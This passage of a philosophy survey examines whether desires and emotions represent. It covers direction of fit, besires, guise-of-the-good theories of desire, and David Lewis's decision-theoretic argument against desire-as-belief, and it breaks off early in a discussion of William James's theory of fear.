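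Even if the metaphor fails, Smith could restate his argument in terms of the tendencies themselves. Mary Coleman raises a more damaging objection, that no single conception of direction of fit supports every step of the argument. If any state that keeps someone working towards p has the right direction of fit, step 2 is plausible, but a sense of duty might qualify, and a critic may think that a sense of duty is a belief. If only what we would ordinarily call desires have it, step 3 is safe, but the critic will deny step 2, since she thinks that duty can give people goals. Smith needs to defend a conception on which both steps are true, without assuming that beliefs don't set goals.

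*What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (2019) addresses a similar gap. It presents apparent counterexamples to the assumption, often made by Humeans, that desires are necessary for motivation because some special feature, such as their direction of fit, enables them to motivate. Stampe's tennis player already gives some reason for caution about this assumption. His belief affects what he does without a desire for the result, although double-faulting out of nerves is not acting for a reason.

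### States with both directions

Some opponents of Hume think that certain states have both directions of fit. Philosophers call these states "besires", and the usual candidates are moral convictions. If a man's conviction that he ought to visit his mother is a besire, it can be true or false, and it can also move him to visit her without any separate desire.

Smith argued in 1994 that the idea of a besire, a single state that is both a belief and a desire, is incoherent if taken literally. If a person with a besire that p perceived that not-p, the besire would have to disappear because it is a belief and persist because it is a desire.

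Danielle Bromwich replied that the two directions need not concern the same content. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief on finding a decisive reason to think it false. The belief also disposes her to be faithful and to disapprove of people who are not, rather than to make adultery wrong. A single state could easily involve all of these dispositions.

The charge of incoherence is also open to doubt for a single content. Smith gave desire two features, that it endures and that it disposes a person to act, and only the first conflicts with being a belief. Suppose a runner's confidence that she will win spurs her on but disappears when she sees a rival cross the line. Her confidence might have both the tendency to lapse that Smith attributes to belief and the power to move her that he attributes to desire.

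So besires are possible, but that doesn't show that anyone has them. The best Humean reply is that a person can lose the motivation to do something while still believing she should do it. A woman worn out by a long illness, for example, may still believe that she should answer her friends' letters but no longer feel moved to do it. It seems simpler to say that she used to have two states and now has one. A defender of besires could answer that her conviction has changed too, but would then need independent evidence of the change.

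Archer's account does rule out a state with both directions, because nothing can behave in an inference both like a statement and unlike one. But a Humean gains little from this. Archer's account concerns what follows from what, and so leaves open whether a state that behaves like a statement could also move someone to act. (*Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) also denies that anything can have both directions, in answer to theories of social institutions. John Searle, for example, held that declaring a meeting closed both describes the meeting as closed and makes it so.)

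### What else a desire might get wrong

Direction of fit does support part of Hume's conclusion, namely that a desire that p does not present p as true. The example of wishing for rain already suggested this, and Smith's account adds some evidence. If a desire that p presented p as true, we would expect it to be sensitive to signs that p is false, but desires mostly are not.

But "direction of fit" is mainly a label for this difference. Saying that desires have a different direction of fit from beliefs does little to explain why an unfulfilled desire is not a mistake, because it mainly restates that desires are not mistaken when the world fails to match them. Each attempt to say something more informative has captured a real feature of many beliefs and desires, but none has explained the whole contrast. Sobel and Copp suspect that the phrase is only a metaphor that gives an intuitive sense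 of the contrast.

The label also applies only to the content p, and a desire might present something else as so. Miracchi and Carter report that Williamson came to hold that to desire p is to believe that p is good. On his view, the world should fit the desire with respect to p, but the desire should fit the world with respect to the proposition that p is good. A woman who wishes for rain would then be wrong if rain would do only harm, though she would still not be wrong about the weather. Someone who holds this view can accept everything Platts said about unfulfilled desires.

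Smith now accepts something close to this. In a footnote to his 2024 article, he writes that an intrinsic desire that p has a correctness condition, namely that p is intrinsically desirable. He takes reasons for the desire to be considerations that support the truth of this condition, just as reasons for a belief support the truth of what someone believes. Smith remains a Humean about motivation, and elsewhere in the article he writes that intrinsic desires are neither true nor false.

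These remarks are consistent, because a state can be incorrect without presenting anything as true. Applauding between the movements of a symphony is incorrect by the customs of most concert halls, but the applause need not present the symphony as finished. To show that a desire represents in the strict sense, we would have to show that it presents its object as good, not only that it is incorrect when the object is bad. We could adapt Smith's test and check whether desires tend to lapse when people realize that what they want is not good. The evidence is mixed. Hume's longing for the fruit stopped when he learned that it would taste bad, but a smoker's craving often persists whatever he learns about cigarettes.

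## Whether desiring something is seeing or believing it to be good

Cigarettes may still seem good to a smoker who believes they are bad for her, so her craving does not show that desire has nothing to do with goodness. A straight stick in water still looks bent after we learn that it is straight, and many philosophers think desire resembles sight in this respect. They accept the "guise of the good", the thesis that we desire things as good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates may have held the simplest version, on which wanting something is just thinking it good. If the thesis is true, desires represent in the strict sense, because a desire for something bad misrepresents it as good.

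### Belief, appearance and formal object

Alex Gregory defends a belief theory of desire in Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017) and later in his book *Desire as Belief* (2021). On his view, to desire to do something is to believe that one has some reason to do it. A woman who wants to swim, for example, believes that something counts in favour of swimming. Because the belief is about reasons and not goodness, Gregory can allow for Milton's Satan, who wants to do things because they are bad, as long as Satan believes he has reasons to do them.

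Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie think that a desire is more like a perception than a belief. In a chapter of the same collection, Oddie writes that to desire something is for it to appear good, and to be averse to it is for it to appear bad. Someone looking through tinted glasses can see a white rose as pink without believing it is, and similarly a thing can appear good to someone who doesn't believe it is good. Oddie's theory is neutral on whether anything really is good, so someone who thinks that nothing has value could accept it and conclude that all desires are illusions.

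A third group, including Sergio Tenenbaum and Karl Schafer, holds that goodness (or, for Schafer, being what ought to be done) is the *formal object* of desire. Baker (2014), in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, explains this by comparison with belief. The content of the belief that it is raining does not mention truth, but to have that belief is to hold it true that it is raining. On the formal-object view, desire is related to goodness as belief is to truth, although goodness is not part of what is desired. The view has to amount to more than the claim that a desire is incorrect when its object is bad, since Smith, a Humean, accepts that claim. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, describe a related proposal by Daniel Friedrich, who also keeps goodness out of the content. He locates the evaluation in a special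 feeling of need, such as the feeling that one must have coffee.

T. M. Scanlon holds that a person has a desire if the thought of something keeps occurring to her "in a favorable light", so that her attention keeps returning to what seems to count in favour of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this account suits desires that are active at the moment better than desires a person has while thinking of other things. The account also covers only one of the ways desire directs attention. A fan who wants Ohio State to win will notice people discussing the game, even if they give her no reason to want a win.

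### How a goal could be mistaken

Many people would say that someone who prefers the end of the world to a scratched finger has made a terrible mistake, even if she has all the ordinary facts right. To say this, they have to reject a premise of Hume's argument. Tenenbaum holds that desires present something as being so, so he can say that she is wrong in much the same way as someone who thinks the sun orbits the earth. Modern Humeans who agree that she is mistaken have to say that a state can be mistaken without presenting anything as being so. Baker lists several ways they might do this. Smith suggests that fully informed people with coherent desires would largely agree in what they want, and that a desire is open to criticism if a person would lose it on becoming fully informed and making her desires coherent. David Velleman holds that certain motives are necessary for being an agent in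 the full sense. Other philosophers treat facts about reasons as basic.

Baker grants that Tenenbaum's explanation is more straightforward than any of these. But it is also less complete. If a desire is inaccurate because its object is bad, we still need to know what makes the object bad. Smith's more complicated account answers this by explaining goodness in terms of what a rational and informed person would want. Tenenbaum's explanation may look simpler partly because it postpones this question.

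Oddie has another argument that desires must represent value. He says that something is admirable if and only if it is fitting to admire it. Here "fitting" cannot mean "what one ought to do", because if a demon will destroy the world unless you admire him, you ought to admire him even though he isn't admirable. Oddie concludes that a fitting attitude is an accurate one, and that admiring the demon misrepresents him.

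He then applies this to goodness. If a thing is good just when it is fitting to favour it, favouring must represent it as good. Favouring a thing also cannot require believing that it is the case. A world with happy egrets in which nobody ever favoured anything would have some value, but nobody could coherently favour that world while believing it to be actual. If desire is an appearance of goodness, it meets both conditions, because it represents its object as good and people can want what they do not believe to be the case.

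The weak point is the step from "fitting" to "accurate". Fittingness might be a standard separate from accuracy, as it seems to be for applause in a concert hall. Smith's correctness condition for desire is a standard of this kind, and it gives the right result about the demon, since wanting something bad is incorrect whatever good may come of wanting it.

Oddie also argues that we need evidence about value, because logical rules about "better than" can't tell us that pleasure is better than pain. If desires are appearances of value, they can supply this evidence, much as sight supplies evidence about colours. Baker answers that people might instead rely on intuitions about what is good. Adding that these intuitions also move us to act would not remove any of the familiar doubts about their reliability. Desires might also be evidence of value without representing it. If people in good psychological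 health mostly pursue good things, their wanting something is a sign that it is good, just as a fever is a sign of infection.

### Making sense of what someone does

Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, though not in order to hear music, news or anything else. A simple action-based theory of desire implies that he wants the radios to be on. Quinn thought that such a state could not make his behaviour intelligible, even in the modest sense of showing what point he saw in it. He held that a desire can do this only if it includes some evaluation of its object as good.

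Oddie compares this man with a woman who has the same habit because a radio's being on seems good to her. She feels drawn to it and is satisfied when the sound comes on. Given how things seem to her, it makes sense for her to turn on radios, whereas the man just finds himself doing it.

In their own chapter of the collection, Döring and Eker reply that an evaluation doesn't help, because learning that the man believes it good in itself to turn on radios, or that it seems so to him, leaves us at least as puzzled as before. They think two questions have become mixed up here, whether the man is pursuing a goal and whether his goal is sensible. His goal may be absurd, but "pursuing an absurd goal is still pursuing a goal". If he instead feels the urge as something alien that keeps interrupting his plans, he may not be pursuing a goal at all, but a Humean can then say that he has a compulsion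 rather than a desire. Desires, unlike compulsions, normally dispose people to form intentions and make plans to get what they want.

This reply seems to work against Quinn. The woman is a better case for the evaluative side, because her behaviour makes more sense than the man's. But unlike him, she feels attraction and satisfaction, and the radio's being on also seems good to her. Sinhababu's Humean theory already counts such feelings among the effects of desire. It is hard to describe someone who has these feelings but to whom the radio's being on does not seem good, so the example cannot show whether the feelings or the appearance of goodness makes her intelligible.

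Both views have a drawback. Quinn's followers must deny that anyone can want something she sees no good in, while Döring and Eker must deny that an action makes sense only if the agent saw some good in it.

### Temptation

Defenders of the appearance theory developed it partly to explain temptation. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we have measured them. Likewise, a cigarette might still seem good to someone who has decided that smoking is worthless. This explanation removes a difficulty for the guise of the good, but it isn't evidence against the Humean, who never expected desires to disappear when judgments change.

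The comparison with illusions also explains only why the desire lasts, not why a tempted smoker sometimes acts on it. A carpenter who has measured two boards will not shorten one because it still looks too long. Baker presses a similar point against R. Jay Wallace, whose account he reads as implying that a desire explains free action only by affecting how the agent sees her reasons. If someone has firmly judged that she should not smoke, and smokes anyway, something other than her judgment about her reasons must have moved her. Wallace himself allows that a vivid desire can make it hard to choose in line with one's judgment. It is unclear what the appearance of goodness then adds to the power to motivate that a Humean attributes to desire.

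Döring and Eker point out that temptation is also a problem for the argument from intelligibility. To explain temptation, the defender says that a thing can seem good to someone who rejects that appearance. But it is unclear why an appearance she rejects would give her action a point in her own eyes. Baker raises the same objection using the example of a man with an urge to turn doorknobs. Suppose he also feels that there is a reason to turn them, and knows that this feeling is a delusion. We would then want to know why he acts on it.

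Gregory thinks that a desire is a belief, so he cannot explain temptation by an illusion. He discusses Amy, a heroin addict who craves the drug but believes that she has very little reason to take it. Gregory suggests that she may have a weak desire that motivates her far more than it should, or a drive that is not a desire, or a mixture of these and a real desire to avoid withdrawal. He gives a similar account of people who think they should exercise but don't. They want to exercise, he says, but the desire fails to motivate them.

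These descriptions are possible, but they weaken the connection between what people want and what they do. They also need independent support, as the Humean reply about depressed patients does. Here, that support would be some sign that Amy's craving is only a drive.

Gregory argues against the appearance theory with an example. He saw a trailer that made *Conan the Barbarian* look thrilling and another that made *The King's Speech* look dull. Friends and reviewers then told him that the first film was terrible and the second was excellent, and his desires changed accordingly. Appearances don't normally change in response to testimony. Telling us that a stick in water is straight, for example, doesn't make it look straight. Gregory concludes that desires are not appearances, because they respond to testimony and deliberation.

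But wanting to see a particular film usually results from wanting to see a good one. A Humean would expect the desire for a particular film to follow beliefs about which films are good, just as Hume's longing for the fruit depended on his belief about its taste. To support a belief theory over Hume's, Gregory would need cases in which testimony changes what people want for its own sake. Advice often fails to change desires of that sort, such as cravings.

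Scanlon's example is a man who keeps poring over newspaper advertisements for computers, though he judges that he has no reason to buy a new one. Gregory replies that the man surely sees some reason to have one, because he would take it if it were free and no trouble. The desire also doesn't have to be strong just because it often comes to mind. Gregory wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants a bacon sandwich, but he thinks about bacon sandwiches more often.

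### Wanting what does not seem good

Döring and Eker argue that desire doesn't require any kind of evaluation. Suppose that, at the start of a meeting, a man remembers a completely unfunny joke that would badly offend some of his colleagues. He sees nothing good about telling it, yet he may feel some desire to do so. Defenders of the guise of the good will probably say that the thought of breaking the solemnity of the meeting appeals to him. That is often true of such impulses, but they would be wrong to insist on it only because their theory requires it.

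Another of their examples seems weaker. Pauline, who loves film, wants to see a director's first feature. Critics either love it or hate it, she has no idea which she will do, and she will regret going if it is bad. Döring and Eker say that she suspends judgment about whether seeing the film would be good, and that seeing it does not appear good to her either. But a person can think a gamble worth taking without knowing how it will turn out. The chance of a masterpiece could seem good to Pauline even if the film does not yet seem good or bad.

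Döring and Eker have a more general objection to the appearance theory. Most desires are standing desires, which people keep while they are asleep or thinking about something else, whereas an appearance is a conscious episode. A defender could say that someone with a standing desire is merely disposed to find the thing good when she thinks of it. They answer that she would then have the desire at times when nothing seems good to her. They are right, so the defender must give up the claim that every desire *is* an appearance of value, but might still claim that every desire tends to produce one.

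They also deny that evaluating something as good is enough for desiring it. Pollyanna, a relentless optimist, goes to prison for a theft she didn't commit and persuades herself that this is good because she will have time to read. She doesn't want to be in prison. Gregory replies to cases like this with the example of a woman who says she doesn't want to see the dentist, then phones and says she wants an appointment. He says she doesn't want the pain but does want to go, all things considered. Perhaps Pollyanna similarly wants the time to read, but it sounds forced to say that she therefore has some desire to be locked up.

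"I believe it is raining, but it is false that it is raining" is hard to make sense of, even though both halves could be true. Baker argues that if desire were tied to goodness as belief is tied to truth, "Smoking is not at all good, but I desire to smoke" should sound just as bad, yet it sounds like an ordinary admission of weakness. The appearance theorist can reply that "The lines look unequal, but they aren't" also sounds fine. But so does "Smoking is not at all good, but I intend to smoke". The reply does not help Tenenbaum or Schafer with that sentence, because both treat intentions as judgments about what is good or ought to be done.

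Baker therefore offers a sentence about how things seem: "I desire to smoke, even though smoking doesn't seem good to me." On Oddie's theory this is a contradiction, but Baker finds it perfectly intelligible. He contrasts it with "I see smoking as good, but it doesn't seem good to me", which sounds awful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, however, that Stampe thought nobody could consistently claim to want something that does not seem good to them.

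The two reactions may come from an ambiguity. In ordinary English, "it doesn't seem good to me" and "I see it as good" usually express opinions. If we read Baker's sentences that way, the smoker who desires to smoke has only one opinion about smoking, while the other speaker contradicts herself. An appearance theorist would expect this pattern. To test the appearance theory, we would have to ask people about a sense of "seems" that they seldom use, and their answers would probably depend on how we explained it.

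### Animals and infants

Rats and babies seem to want things, though they have no concept of goodness. Gregory's belief theory has the most difficulty explaining this. Gregory thinks we could be generous and say that a cat believes it has a reason to drink milk, in whatever limited way a cat can grasp reasons. Or we could be strict and say that animals have drives instead of desires, so that "the cat wants milk" is a loose way of talking, like "the car doesn't want to start". He is willing to be generous about chimpanzees and strict about salmon. The problem with the strict answer is that we explain a cat's trip to the kitchen in the same way as a person's, by what it wants and where it expects to find it.

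Oddie says that his cat Cloudy can see that a bowl is empty without having a concept of emptiness. People also experience many more shades of colour than they have concepts for, and get their colour concepts from those experiences. He suggests that desires relate to the concept of goodness in the same way, so food can seem good to Cloudy even though Cloudy cannot think it is good.

This shows that a cat *could* have appearances of value, but not that it does. Cloudy treats empty bowls differently from full ones, which is evidence that the bowl looks empty to him. Our only evidence that food looks *good* to him seems to be that he pursues it, which a Humean explains by saying that he wants it. Baker argues that before we credit a creature with thoughts about value, it should not only pursue and avoid things but also show that it regards some of its ends as worthy of pursuit and others as unworthy.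 Very few animals, if any, obviously do this.

The formal-object view avoids this problem by leaving goodness out of the content of desire. Baker objects that the relation it uses instead is obscure, since the only uncontroversial example is the relation between belief and truth. Schafer tries to explain the relation by comparing desires to commands, which he says present something as what ought to be done, just as assertions present something as true. It is odd to say "Close the door!" and then answer "No" when someone asks whether he should close it. But Baker explains this more simply. People give commands to get something done, so a speaker who then says it shouldn't be done defeats her own purpose.

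### Desire and what ought to be

Lauria agrees that desires represent, but he thinks goodness is the wrong property. On his view, to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be, in the sense of "cancer ought not to exist", which is not an instruction to anyone. This "ought" is part of how a desire represents its content, not part of the content itself. Lauria says that a vicious Romeo may be lucky enough to get what he wants even though his desire is incorrect.

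One of Lauria's reasons is that desires seem to end once we think we have what we want. If Sam is gazing at Niagara Falls and says "I want to see Niagara Falls", his companion will be baffled. Seeing the falls can still appear good to him, so a theory based on goodness does not explain why the desire has gone. Lauria thinks norms do explain it, because they lapse when somebody meets them. For example, once Sam has answered a question he ought to answer, he no longer ought to answer it.

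But many norms do not lapse when they are met. Prisoners ought to have enough to eat, even in a prison that feeds them well. Oddie gives a better account of Sam, using the example of Héloïse, who would much rather that God existed than not. She begins in doubt, becomes convinced that God exists, and later becomes convinced that God does not. She stops hoping once she is no longer in doubt, but her preference stays the same throughout. "Desire" can mean either the hope or the preference, and only the hope depends on being unsure.

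Lauria also argues that evaluations explain desires and so cannot be identical with them. He once wanted a paper plane on a whim, and his desire becomes less mysterious when he adds that he finds paper planes beautiful. He says this explanation would be empty if wanting the plane were the same as evaluating it positively. That doesn't follow, because there may be two evaluations. A plane's looking beautiful could make *having* one seem good, and so explain the desire in the way Stampe and Oddie would expect.

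### Baker's comparison

Baker compares how much the appearance theory and the Humean theory each explain with how much each has to assume. He does not claim to refute the appearance theory. The Humean posits independent beliefs and desires, and the appearance theorist adds a necessary connection between wanting a thing and its seeming good. Baker considers what this addition might explain and finds that, in most cases, the Humean can explain it equally well.

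One of Baker's examples is how desire feels. Oddie once argued that a desired thing has a "magnetic appeal" and seems to need pursuing, and that the good just is what needs pursuing. Baker calls this a pun on "need", since a tired man who says "I need a beer" is not reporting a requirement. Oddie now also thinks the argument fails, but for a different reason. Something could seem to need pursuing without seeming good, even if the good is what needs pursuing, just as the morning star can appear to be the brightest body in the morning sky without appearing to be the brightest in the evening sky, even if one planet is both. Baker adds that when he attends to his own desires he finds a vague nagging feeling, which either theory can accommodate.

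The exception is the possibility of mistaken goals, where Baker admits that the guise of the good has a real but not decisive advantage. Having fewer assumptions favours the Humean only if both sides are explaining the same facts, and here they disagree about what the facts are. If we are sure that a person who prefers the end of the world has misjudged something, as she might misjudge the distance to a dog, we have a reason to accept the extra connection between desire and goodness. We do not need that connection if we only think that her preference is appalling, or that no sensible person would have it.

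## David Lewis's argument from decision theory

Gregory's belief theory also faces an argument that does not depend on examples of what people want. David Lewis gave it first in *Desire as belief* (1988) and then, more simply, in *Desire as belief II* (1996), both reprinted in 1999. He argued that if a rational person's desires always matched her beliefs about what is good, she could not change her mind in the way decision theory requires.

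Lewis begins with a department that must hire one of two philosophers. Neiss is your old friend and would be a pleasant colleague, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe this would be good, all things considered. An anti-Humean says that your belief moved you to act against your desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold, and that you do want to hire the best candidate, even though you feel no enthusiasm for it.

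This reply leaves open whether the cold desire is anything more than the belief that hiring Meane would be good. To test that idea, Lewis states it as an equation. Let A be a proposition, such as that the department hires Meane, and let G be the proposition that A is good. As in the formula for expected value, C(G) is how confident someone is of G, and V(A) is how much she wants A. The thesis that Lewis calls "Desire as Belief" is that, for any rational person,

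V(A) = C(G).

Both sides run from 0 to 1, so someone who is 40 percent confident that hiring Meane would be good wants it to degree 0.4. Lewis treats goodness as all or nothing to keep the proof simple, and he does not say what goodness consists in.

### How the contradiction arises

Decision theorists usually hold that a rational person learns by "conditionalizing". Her new confidence in a proposition is the confidence she already had in it *given* what she has now learned. If she learns that the department has hired Meane, her new confidence in G is her old C(G given A). The argument then has four steps:

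1. Before she learns A, the thesis holds, so V(A) = C(G).
2. After she learns A, it still holds, so her new V(A) equals her old C(G given A).
3. Learning A does not change V(A).
4. Therefore C(G given A) = C(G).

Step 3 comes from the expected-value formula, in which V(A) depends only on the values of the ways A might come true and on how likely each is given A. Learning A does not change those likelihoods, and Lewis assumes that it does not change the values either.

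The conclusion is that A and G are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change her credence in the other. This might be true of her now, but the four steps apply to every rational state of mind. A and G must therefore stay independent whatever she learns, and they do not if she learns "A or G". Suppose that C(A) = 0.5, C(G) = 0.4 and the two are independent.

| Possibility | Before | After learning "A or G" |
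|---|---|---|
| A and G | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| A but not G | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| G but not A | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 |

The first three rows add up to 0.7 before she learns anything. Learning "A or G" rules out the last row, and she divides each of the others by 0.7 so that they add up to 1. Her confidence in G rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57. But C(G given A) is still 0.4, because the ratio between the first two rows hasn't changed.

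If the department hires Meane, "A or G" is bound to be true, so learning it gives her no new information about what hiring Meane would be like. Her desire for the hire should therefore stay at 0.4, even though she is now 57 percent confident that it would be good. The two numbers differ because V(A) is assessed on the supposition that A is true and C(G) is not.

"A or G" is an odd thing to learn, but Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, get the same result with "not both A and G". A reliable colleague might tell her that if the department has hired Meane, it has not done a good thing. With the same starting numbers, C(G given A) falls to 0, while C(G) falls only to 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. According to the thesis, she should then want A to degree 0.25, even though she is sure that A is not good if it has happened.

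Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that weakening the thesis to say that V(A) and C(G) are only nearly equal, or proportional, does not save it, since the gap between them can be large in either direction. Lewis also extended his 1988 proof to degrees of goodness.

### Rejecting an assumption

The argument assumes that a rational person could learn "A or G" and nothing more. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this is the natural assumption to challenge. Even if all learning is conditionalizing, he says, it may be impossible to learn some propositions without also changing one's views about what is good. This is hard to rule out. But the colleague's remark about Meane seems an ordinary thing to learn, so a defender of the thesis would have to explain why one couldn't learn it without such a change.

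Bradley and List would exclude such remarks for mixing facts with values. They restrict the thesis to purely factual propositions and consider a person whose beliefs about the facts are independent of her beliefs about what is good. A and G stay independent however many facts she learns, so the thesis holds.

Many people are not like this, however. If the hiring committee has read both candidates' work carefully, hearing that it chose Meane is evidence that hiring Meane would be good. Bradley and List say that in such cases we should give up step 3, since learning A can naturally change how we evaluate A. But V(A) already takes this evidence into account, because it depends on what she expects *given* that the committee chooses Meane, so it seems more natural to give up the thesis.

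Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) make a better case against step 3 in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*. They argue that it conflicts with the usual interpretation of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. On that interpretation, V(A) measures how welcome the news of A would be. Someone who is almost certain to survive the day would not be very excited to hear that she will. Once she has learned A, hearing it again is no news, so V(A) moves to the neutral point.

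Lewis defended step 3 by considering outcomes described in every relevant respect, including what is good in them. He imagined one in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever. He valued this outcome highly because, by hypothesis, pain is good in it. His own opinion of pain affected only how likely he thought the outcome was. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a complete description must include a claim about its own goodness, and that an anti-Humean need not believe there are propositions of that kind.

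Oddie's example of Héloïse suggests another defence of step 3. Her hope ended once she was convinced, but her preference did not. Step 3 is false if V measures something like hope, but much more plausible if V measures preference, which is what anti-Humeans usually want to connect with beliefs about the good. Bradley and Stefánsson themselves say that a person's ranking of outcomes need not change when she learns A, even though the numbers do.

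They also object to the simple thesis on grounds that do not involve learning. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, so on the thesis your desire for this should be close to 1. But you want both saved about twice as much, and confidence cannot exceed 1. To keep the thesis, you would have to be less than 50 percent confident that saving Ann would be good. So the strength of a desire has to reflect *how* good something would be, as well as how likely it is to be good.

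Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's result but suggested that anti-Humeans could escape it by adopting causal decision theory. On this theory the value of an act depends on what it would bring about, and learning that you will perform it can change that value. In the puzzle with the two boxes, taking both looks better before you choose than after you learn that you will take both, since you then expect the closed box to be empty. Step 3 therefore fails. (Lewis was a causal decision theorist about choice, but he thought that the evidential theory correctly measures how desirable things are, including things nobody can bring about.)

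Williams argues that this escape fails. For someone who is certain how outcomes depend on her acts, the causal and evidential values are the same, so Lewis's proof applies to her. One version of causal decision theory avoids the contradiction. It uses the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I did this, that would happen", and it lets us read "A is good" as a conditional of the same kind. But Williams thinks this version gives terrible advice. Suppose the devil offers you one sweet for not playing a game and two for playing, but if you play and a very long series of coin flips all land heads, you go to hell. On some leading theories of conditionals, it is true that the coins would not all land heads if you played, so this version ignores the risk of hell and implies that you should play.

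### Making the belief conditional

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, proposed changing the thesis to

V(A) = C(G given A).

The new thesis removes the mismatch. When the woman learns "A or G", both sides stay at 0.4, and when she hears her colleague's remark, both fall to 0. The thesis is also more plausible in itself, because she cares about whether hiring Meane would be good if it happened.

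Lewis replied in 1996 that this is "not the right form of anti-Humeanism". Campbell (2017) reconstructs his reasoning in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*. Lewis thought that Price's thesis could be restated with a single proposition, that something objectively good happens, in place of a separate G for each A. Any two rational people with the same initial beliefs and the same evidence would then have the same desires. Lewis aimed to refute a different view, on which beliefs fix desires but equally rational and well-informed people may want different things.

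Campbell answers that the proposition could vary from person to person. It could, but the thesis would then have very little content. If a woman cares only about her family's safety, "something good happens" could mean, for her, that her family is safe. How much she wants anything will then equal her confidence that her family will be safe given that it happens, and a Humean would say the same about her.

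Campbell also thinks Lewis's original argument is unsound. He argues that if the simple thesis is true, C(G) must always equal C(something good happens given A), so A and G can never diverge in the way the table shows. But if G is an ordinary proposition, the arithmetic in the table applies to it. If C(G) is only shorthand for a conditional confidence, Campbell is defending something like Price's thesis rather than the one Lewis attacked. Lewis had also argued earlier that, except in trivial cases, no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability in this way. Campbell notes that this result is controversial.

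Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, extends Price's view by allowing degrees of goodness. On Broome's view, a rational person wants A to the degree that she expects things to be good given A. This degree is the usual expected value, with degrees of goodness as the values of the outcomes. The view gives a sensible answer about Ann and Bob, since a world in which both survive can be better than one in which only Ann does.

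Broome thinks that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept his thesis, because they can still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what is good. Williams points out that the thesis covers only beliefs about how good complete outcomes are, while an anti-Humean may also want to say that the belief that giving this money to charity is good can motivate someone. *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) shows that Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

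### Letting "good" depend on the person

Lewis's proof keeps G the same while the woman's beliefs change. Hájek and Pettit observe that on some theories of value G would change too. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", as on a view G. E. Moore called subjectivism, the sentence expresses different propositions for different people, and perhaps for one person at different times. When the woman's confidence shifts, G may shift too, in just the way needed to keep V(A) equal to C(G).

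Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new G for every state of mind, we can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability, but we have no reason to think that proposition means that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that even believers in objective goodness may hold that what is right depends on the agent's beliefs. Many consequentialists, for instance, say that the right act is the one that produces the most good on average, given the agent's own estimate of the chances. Her belief that an act is right could then match her desire to do it.

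A drawback of the consequentialist version is that someone who knows her own estimates can work out which act is right in this sense. She will usually be close to certain about it, but her desires to do various things may have any strength. The subjectivist version avoids Lewis's proof with less difficulty. But a belief that one approves of something is a belief about one's own attitudes, and a Humean can agree that rational people's desires match such beliefs.

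### What the argument refutes

If we accept step 3 and the usual rule for learning, Lewis has refuted the claim that for each A there is one fixed proposition G such that any rational person's desire for A always equals her confidence in G. The refutation doesn't depend on the content of G. Piller points out in *Doing What Is Best* that the argument would work equally well against an egoist who thinks we should want things to the extent that we believe they are good for us.

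Piller concludes that something must be wrong with the argument, because a rational person who judges that an act is best will surely want to do it. But Lewis's proof leaves room for this when the person is certain. If C(G) = 1, then C(G given A) = 1 as well, and she can want A to degree 1 both before and after she learns that it is true. The proof causes trouble when she is unsure whether A is good. (John Collins argued in 1988 that a version of the thesis without numbers also conflicts with plausible rules for revising beliefs.)

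The result therefore supports Hume much less than it first seems to. It doesn't refute Price's thesis, which still allows a rational person's beliefs to determine what she wants. Humeans also didn't need the simple thesis to be false. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Smith as saying that a Humean can accept that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, so long as the beliefs and desires remain distinct states. The argument threatens Gregory's theory only if the strength of a desire has to match a belief that is not conditional on getting what one wants. He could say that how much someone wants to swim depends on how much reason she thinks there would be for swimming, given that she swims.

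Oddie and Stampe's view that desires are appearances of the good avoids Lewis's argument more easily, because appearances, like the Müller-Lyer illusion, do not change by conditionalizing. When the woman learns "A or G", hiring Meane can seem just as good to her as before, although she is now more confident that it would be good. Her desire then differs from her belief, which the appearance theory allows.

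In 1994 Oddie wrote that Lewis's argument, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to reducing realism about value to absurdity, though he argued that it was not sound. He thought an ideal person would want things exactly as much as she believed them to be good, and Lewis seemed to have proved that no rational person could continue to do this. Price's formula suggests a less demanding ideal, in which the strength of her desire for a thing matches her confidence that it would be good if it came about.

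## Whether emotions represent

Emotions pose a harder problem for Hume than desires do. If a woman is terrified of a friendly old dog, most people would say she is wrong about the dog. A Humean has to say that the mistake lies in something that accompanies her fear, as with anger at an innocent friend. Whether this can work depends on what fear is.

### Fear as a feeling of the body

Common sense holds that we meet a bear, are frightened and run. William James, in *What is an Emotion?* (1884), put the steps in a different order. He thought that seeing the bear directly causes changes in the body, such as a pounding heart and trembling, and that our feeling of these changes is the fear. In his words, we are "afraid because we tremble". (He meant this only for emotions with a distinct bodily expression, and set aside quieter states such as the pleasure of solving a problem.)

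James asks us to imagine a strong fear and then subtract the quick heartbeat, shallow breathing, weak limbs and every other bodily feeling. He thinks only a cold, intellectual perception would remain. He also describes bodily reactions that do not seem to depend on our opinions. When a friend goes near the edge of a precipice, we shrink back even though we know he is safe and do not distinctly imagine him falling.

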